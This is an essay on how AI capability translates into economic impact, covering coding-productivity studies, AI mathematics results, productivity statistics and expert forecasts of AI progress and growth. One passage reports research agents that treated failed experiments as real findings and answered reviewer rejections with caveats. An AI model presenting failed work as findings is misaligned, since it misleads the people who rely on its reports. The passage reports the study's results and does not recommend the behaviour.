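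The search for solutions was cheap. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which puts the cost at roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. Willison (2026), a software developer, took this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, which would put all ten at under $20,000. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

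A Lean check makes a hidden error in the reasoning very unlikely. It can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, so an expert still has to compare them. The check also doesn't show how often the model fails. Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it tried without success. Solving ten problems out of 20 would be a much higher success rate than solving ten out of 2,000.

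Checking a proof that has not been formally verified takes scarce expert time. OpenAI attempted the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In September, the company announced a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids.

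These systems are therefore superhuman at programming contests and very probably at some kinds of mathematical problems. Nobody has shown that they are better than the best mathematicians at research as a whole, which includes choosing the problems.

Axios suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That's plausible, since both fields use a lot of mathematics, but a new theorem only has economic value once someone finds a use for it. AI may also harm mathematics itself. Terence Tao, a mathematician quoted by Willison, worries that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas if even a rumour about a problem leads others to work on it with AI.

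### From lines of code to finished software

A software developer groups related code changes into a "commit", then submits one or more commits as a "pull request", which colleagues check before adding it to the product. A "release" is a version of the product packaged for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, since many apparent non-users in the same week might have been using AI privately. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

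| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Developers tend to add new tools to their old ones, so Demirer and colleagues sum the effects. Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. It may therefore miss releases that developers made with those agents' help.

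The developers chose when to start using AI, and they may have done so just as they began a busy project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Developers had a burst of activity after adopting either tool, but the long-run increase in commits was zero for one and about 23% for the other. Even if busy projects explain all of that 23%, it is far below the 109% increase for agents that work alongside developers.

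Demirer and colleagues then fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete figures. If every quantity is 1 before AI, the model can be written like this:

Output of a step = [0.75 × (output of the previous step)⁻³ + 0.25 × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. If the amount of code rises to 3.28 times its old level, as it did with autocomplete, and human effort stays the same, the formula gives 54% more files changed. Applying it again at each later step gives 30% more commits and eventually 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 36% and 10%.

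With unlimited code, the same calculation gives only 9.5% more releases. A tool that only wrote code would already have delivered almost all of its possible benefit.

The model is very simplified, and other formulas might fit the same few figures equally well. But it helps explain why agents did better than autocomplete. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, so they probably helped with some later steps too.

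### More apps, but no more use of them

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years, but recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000.

There seems to have been little demand for these extra apps. Demirer and colleagues measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found that the total was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

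One explanation is that developers still have to test an app, improve it and find out what customers want, and AI has done less to speed up that work. Another is that the apps are as good as before but people have no more time to discover and use them. In that case, even a perfect programming machine would mostly move users from one app to another.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. A firm that automates its invoices gains from the program even if nobody downloads it.

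### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that writes software for paying customers, covering January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the product per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

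At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, they compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to other developers there in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Much of the gain came with continued use rather than immediately.

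The true effect could be smaller. Two other methods gave average increases after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to check.

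The company relied on AI to close the gap. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to approval.

It's not clear whether the company removed this bottleneck or just lowered its standards. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is encouraging. But that measure would miss faults that appear months later, or code that becomes harder to maintain because nobody understands it.

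He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case. Even there, AI's effect was only about 12% in code projects started before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones, and the 12% was not statistically significant. They note that an earlier field study found experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. Those developers used early-2025 tools on mature projects, so the older tools and the older code may both help explain the difference.

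### A superhuman result applied to a small cost

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs and runs automatic tests to select the best ones. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which on average recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It had also made an important routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

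By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by about 5%.

These are Google's own figures. Google spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, so a 0.7% saving could be worth hundreds of millions, but that is still less than 0.01% of American GDP.

The same kind of improvement also can't continue indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a routine already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. AI could quickly speed up many such routines and then run out of easy ones, which would produce a temporary spurt rather than lasting acceleration.

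### Can AI do research on AI?

AI research could be an exception to these limits, because a system that improves AI could lead to a better system that improves it further. Most tests of this ability have a score that a program can calculate, such as the time needed to train a small model. AI agents have beaten human experts on several of these tests.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

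The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as real findings and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

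AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts in every one of dozens of rounds, often for reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Stronger models have appeared since. But the result fits the evidence from software, because AI did best where a computer could check the work and worst where someone had to judge whether it was worth doing.

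Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution to research is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

Return to research × AI's boost to research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second number, the percentage by which each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that it is actually 9%.

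For example, if algorithms became twice as efficient, the index would rise by about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, that would make research about 50% more productive. Research would have to become twice as productive for the next round of progress to be as large as the last, so the acceleration would fade.

The 9% figure is very uncertain because it relies mostly on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about four times for its staff. The figure also seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

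Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nobody outside the company has checked this, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In Demirer and colleagues' study, agents working alongside developers raised lines of code about eightfold but releases by only 20%.

Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could become much better at tasks that are easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at work with little data and no clear test of success.

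### The productivity figures

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official data in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, since the rate was 2.1% the quarter before. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. It grew faster, by 2.8% a year, during the computer-led revival from 1995 to 2004.

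The timing makes it hard to credit AI with most of the acceleration in productivity. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates its start to the beginning of 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coding agents weren't in wide use until 2025, so they can't have started the acceleration, though they could have contributed to recent growth.

A large improvement in software would also be hard to see in these figures. If software is 2% of GDP and AI made the whole industry 30% more productive, total output would rise by about 0.6%. Spread over three years, that would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 by the same amount, from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, after revising its data, mainly those on hours worked.

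Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. This is nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, which falls between Acemoglu's forecast and that of Aghion and Bunel.

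### Why this time could be different

AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Anthropic's has grown faster. At that pace, sales worth 0.1% of GDP would reach 2.7% in three years. Computers' share of income has not kept rising since about 2000. If AI's share does keep rising, each further improvement in AI will add more to growth.

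But revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, though the extra work may still have been worth the money, since $856 is far less than a developer's monthly salary. Revenue could also understate the benefit, because many people use chatbots for free or would pay more than they do.

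A stronger reason to expect a larger effect is that these systems can also take over the next task. Deep Blue could do nothing beyond choosing chess moves. AI coding tools first completed lines of code, then wrote whole pull requests, and now review other pull requests. In mathematics, the model that found the proofs also helped write them up and translated them into a form a computer could check.

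So far, AI has mostly moved the bottleneck in software from writing code to reviewing it and finding users. Some of the remaining steps may be much harder to automate, because no program can quickly test whether a research question is interesting or whether customers will want a product. If AI learns to handle them, the gap between commits and releases should narrow, and people should use more of the new software. Demirer and colleagues' data cover only about a year of coding agents, too short a period to tell whether either change has begun.

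## Should superhuman capability and transformative impact be forecast separately?

Forecasting whether AI will transform the economy requires predicting what its potential users will do, as well as whether it will surpass people at particular tasks. AI has already beaten the best human team at a programming contest, but in Demirer and colleagues' study, AI coding tools raised software releases by only about 30%.

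### What would settle each question

The forecasting website Metaculus has questions about when a single AI system will pass a list of tests. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Both concern capability, whereas GDP growth measures impact. A system could pass the tests and complete long tasks without anyone using it for work.

Other questions are harder to classify. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts in 2023. They asked 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. This makes it a capability question, but it is also partly economic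 because the machine has to cost less than the worker.

Grace and colleagues count full automation of labour as reached once machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they again told respondents to ignore adoption. Despite its name, the milestone is therefore about capability rather than economic impact. Labour could be fully automatable by this definition while most people still had jobs.

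Some smaller milestones in the survey mix capability and impact, such as producing a Top 40 pop song or a New York Times best-selling novel. A song's place in the charts depends on listeners and marketing as well as on its quality.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of question more carefully. Their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents first estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, then forecast economic growth in each case.

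In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

These probabilities still depend on opinion, because respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would say fitted best. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport, since a forecaster who expects 20% of a panel to choose a scenario isn't necessarily giving that scenario a 20% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected an error about a question of this kind in *Introducing LEAP*, which presents its regular panel of AI experts.

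Experts may not agree on whether a capability milestone has already been reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small, but experts would have much less room to dispute whether a growth threshold had been met.

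The table below gives recent forecasts. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The AGI forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last three rows show the economists' answers in Karger and colleagues' survey.

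| Event or measure | What would settle it | Forecast | Date of survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | The machines' ability and cost | 50% chance by 2042 | December 2024 |
| Machines can do every occupation | The machines' ability and cost | 50% chance by 2098 | December 2024 |
| AGI exists | Whether most of an expert panel agrees | 80% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens | April–May 2026 |
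| AI progress by 2030 is rapid | Which scenario an expert panel thinks fits best | 14% chance | October 2025–February 2026 |
| US GDP growth, 2025–2029 | National accounts | 2.5% a year | October 2025–February 2026 |
| US GDP growth, 2045–2049 | National accounts | 2.5% a year | October 2025–February 2026 |

A forecast of dramatic AI progress doesn't necessarily contradict a forecast of ordinary economic growth. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves AI. In principle, that could happen while GDP kept growing at 2.5%, but only if the rest of the economy responded very slowly.

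### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts has asked about both tasks and occupations in four surveys. The table shows when researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all of them:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
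| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, or at least be close to it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, already called the two questions "logically similar".

Researchers may expect a real delay. They might think of tasks as short, separate exercises, and of occupations as also involving coordination and surprises. Or they may have ignored the instruction about adoption and imagined a world in which nobody had a job. Either way, their answers would reflect something like the weak links that economists describe. But the definition covers *every* task, including coordination, so a real delay doesn't fit it well.

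The gap could instead be a framing effect, where the way a question is asked changes the answer. Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem further away.

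Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the 2023 survey. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance for particular years, and their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats the gap as a framing effect, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a long delay between reaching it and automating every job would be unsurprising.

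Researchers may also hold inconsistent beliefs. The 2023 survey can't show this for any individual, because different people answered the question about tasks (1,714 people) and the one about occupations (774). A survey could test for it by asking the same people both questions with identical instructions. A third question, about how many people would still have jobs, would separate expectations about adoption from expectations about ability.

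According to Portfolio, the survey researchers don't know why the gap in the latest results is so large, but they think differences in definition and wording may contribute. Framing very likely explains at least part of it. The 56-year gap is therefore a poor estimate of how long the economy would take to catch up with AI, especially since both questions leave out adoption.

The choice of which question to report greatly affects what readers learn. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave 2059 as its main result (later revised to 2060) and left out the answers about occupations, which pointed to 2164. The latest survey is also limited because only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, and the answers were over 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

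### Linking the two forecasts

A forecaster can treat capability and impact as separate events and still connect them:

Chance of high growth = (chance of the capability × chance of high growth with it) + (chance of no capability × chance of high growth without it)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some broad capability by 2030. She thinks very high growth by 2035 has a 20% chance if AI reaches that capability by 2030 and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability of very high growth is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128, or about 13%.

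If she raises the 20% to 60%, the total becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.368, or about 37%. Becoming certain that the capability will arrive would raise her original total only to 20%. She would learn more from seeing what happens after AI reaches the milestone than from another excellent test score.

The chance of high growth with the capability should depend mainly on three things:

- **Breadth.** A chess program justifies a probability close to zero, however certain it is to win. A system that can do most of the work in many industries justifies a much higher one.
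- **Missing inputs.** The probability should be lower if the work also needs laboratories, robots, electricity or permits that nobody has yet supplied.
- **Adoption time.** Five years is short compared with the roughly four decades that electric motors took to provide half of factory power. The same capability would justify a higher probability if the deadline were 2060.

A forecaster could estimate the conditions for transformative impact separately. If she gives a 70% chance that the system is broad enough, a 60% chance that the other inputs are available and a 50% chance that firms adopt it in time, multiplying them gives 21%. But each estimate should assume that the earlier conditions hold. A very broad system could help build the missing inputs and make adoption easier, so the last two figures might be 80% and 70%, which would raise the result to 39%.

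The chance of high growth *without* the capability can also matter. If the milestone requires robots that can do any housework, AI that only does research and office work might transform the economy first. In that case, 2% would be too low an estimate of that chance.

Published estimates of how AI capability would affect economic growth vary a lot. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. In Karger and colleagues' own survey, the economists' combined forecasts imply less than a 10% chance that annual growth will exceed 10% in 2045–2049, even if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The estimates have different conditions and dates, but those differences probably don't explain the whole disagreement.

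AI researchers seem to expect a delay between machines becoming able to do everything and technological progress speeding up dramatically. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would be after 30 years. A forecast without a deadline would not show this difference.

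### What economists expect after rapid progress

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey thought substantial AI progress was likely but didn't expect it to change growth much:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting these growth rates by their probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches the economists' overall forecast. For 2045–2049, they expected growth of 3.5% a year if AI progress was rapid, with a typical range of 1% to 7%. The AI experts expected 5.3%. The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, which would be a large gain but far short of another industrial revolution.

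*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons, including the slow spread of earlier technologies, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

Karger and colleagues also tested Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about AI. They divided the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts, combining slow and moderate progress into one scenario for this calculation.

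| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% |

Leaving out individual uncertainty, about 98% of the disagreement was about AI's effects rather than its progress. This seems to contradict Cunningham and is a strong argument for asking about effects separately.

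But disagreement about AI progress matters little in this calculation partly because the economists expect rapid progress to add little growth. If one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%, and both expect growth of 3.3% with it and 2.3% without it, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.6%. If both instead expected 20% growth after rapid progress, their forecasts would be 4.1% and 7.6%. Cunningham could easily be right about people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI.

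Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. But the growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart, so separating them would probably change the shares by just a point or two. More seriously, respondents may have imagined different systems when they read about rapid progress. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent. They also acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

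A later result also supports separate forecasts. In February 2026, the institute's regular panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey had, but made similar economic forecasts. Because the panels contained different people, this doesn't prove that anyone changed their view of AI but not of growth.

### Reasons to keep the forecasts apart

The history of narrow systems is the simplest reason to forecast superhuman capability and transformative impact separately. Someone who correctly predicted superhuman chess or cheap computing would have been badly wrong to conclude that economic growth would break from its trend. The same could happen with much broader systems, because weak links, the tasks those systems don't improve, could still limit total output.

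The same technology can also have different effects in different places. The Gradient cites research by Comin and Mestieri, who found that how intensively countries used new technologies explained a large part of the differences in their incomes in the twentieth century. A capability forecast can't capture such differences, because a system's test results are the same wherever people use it.

Politics can also keep a capable technology from spreading. In 1954, people hoped that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. The Gradient adds that any list of tasks may leave out work that turns out to be essential. A system could then pass every test on the list and still have little effect.

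Separate forecasts are also easier to learn from. If someone predicts that AI will transform the economy by 2035 and it doesn't, AI may have improved slowly, or capable AI may have had less effect on the economy than expected. The forecaster would need to correct a different assumption in each case. By 2030, Karger and colleagues should be able to check the economists' expectations about AI and about growth separately.

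### Reasons not to separate them completely

The gap between capability and impact should shrink as systems become more general. A machine that does one task needs people to supply everything else, whereas one that can do every task could also design the new factory, build the robots and train the staff. Laws, raw materials and slow experiments could still cause delays, but the machine could supply many of the inputs that are usually missing. For a system this general, the capability forecast would contain most of the information needed to forecast its impact, at least over several decades.

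Automated AI research is a narrower capability, but it could matter more than its share of the economy suggests. If AI could do this research without people, it might quickly acquire many of the abilities it lacked. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who waited for automated AI research to appear in GDP could miss the event that made later growth likely.

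Tests of this ability therefore deserve more attention than most capability milestones. The evidence so far is mixed, since Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering for a research paper but could not produce an acceptable paper. Even successful automation would speed up the wider economy only if the resulting systems could get past its bottlenecks.

Impact measures may also arrive too late to guide policy. Karger and colleagues' growth question uses five-year averages, so nobody can settle the forecast for 2025–2029 until 2030. If growth accelerated in 2029, the average would barely rise. A government that waited for growth to pass a threshold before preparing for mass unemployment could start several years late. It would do better to act on capability forecasts and use the expected delay before impact to prepare.

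These are good reasons to connect the two forecasts, but not to merge them. Someone who believes that AI research is the decisive capability can assign a high probability to rapid growth once AI can do it. Others can then see which number they disagree with.

### Harm may not wait for growth

Jones argues that the weak links that delay the gains from AI may also speed up the harm. His examples include an attack on the financial system and the use of AI to hack a virology laboratory.

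Suppose a payment depends on ten computer systems. A bank that wants to process payments twice as fast has to speed up all the slow ones, while a criminal can stop every payment by disabling any one of the ten.

Attacks can also fail at any step. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, because a computer can do most of the work, but defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and backups can limit the damage. The asymmetry is a reason to worry about particular kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that AI will do more harm than good.

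*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took further action. According to MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), that number fell to five when the experts assumed reasonable, cost-effective precautions.

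The experts specialise in AI risk, so they may be more worried than other researchers. MIT FutureTech also warns against adding the probabilities together, because the risks overlap. Even so, growth is a poor measure of danger. An event counts as a catastrophe if it kills more than a million people or causes more than $100 billion in financial losses. That sum is about 0.3% of American GDP, so a loss of that size could be hard to distinguish from normal variation in annual growth.

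A catastrophe could also keep growth low. Some economists in Karger and colleagues' survey said that social unrest, war or a threat to human survival could reduce GDP after rapid AI progress. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of serious harm separately, since slow growth doesn't imply safety. That chance may depend less on the breadth of a system's abilities than on whether it can do one dangerous task.

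### Milestones between a test and GDP

Some measures could show, long before growth changes, whether capability is turning into impact. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real jobs. On tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

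The measure used by Mertens and colleagues is closer to real economic work than a programming contest is, but it still covers separate tasks. Suppose a job requires ten tasks in a row, nobody corrects mistakes, and a failure in one task doesn't make another more likely. AI that is 88% reliable on each task would finish the whole job correctly 28% of the time, and AI that is 97% reliable would do so 74% of the time. The range they project for 2030 therefore includes both a system that needs constant supervision and one that could work alone fairly often.

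A more useful milestone would be the share of a whole workflow that AI completes without people. In software, the workflow could start when a customer reports a fault and end when the repaired program is running on the customer's computer. In drug research, it could run from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for human trials. Companies could measure this share every month, and it would rise only if AI handled both the awkward steps and the easy ones.

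Forecasts already exist for some simpler measures. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected people to use generative AI during 10.1% of American work hours in 2030, or 24.2% if AI progress was rapid, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. According to Portfolio, the experts on the institute's regular panel expected 18%. The economists also expected AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2024.

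These figures measure adoption rather than benefit. An hour counts as AI-assisted even if the assistance saves only a minute. If AI took over a job completely, the person's hours would disappear from the figures, so the measure could fall just as the impact became large. Electricity use has a similar problem, because more efficient chips could reduce it while AI did more work.

The share of workflows that AI completes alone avoids these problems but is easy to manipulate. A company could raise it simply by no longer checking the results. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI use grew. The measure should therefore count only work that is at least as good as when people did it. For software, this may mean waiting several months to see whether a fix keeps working.
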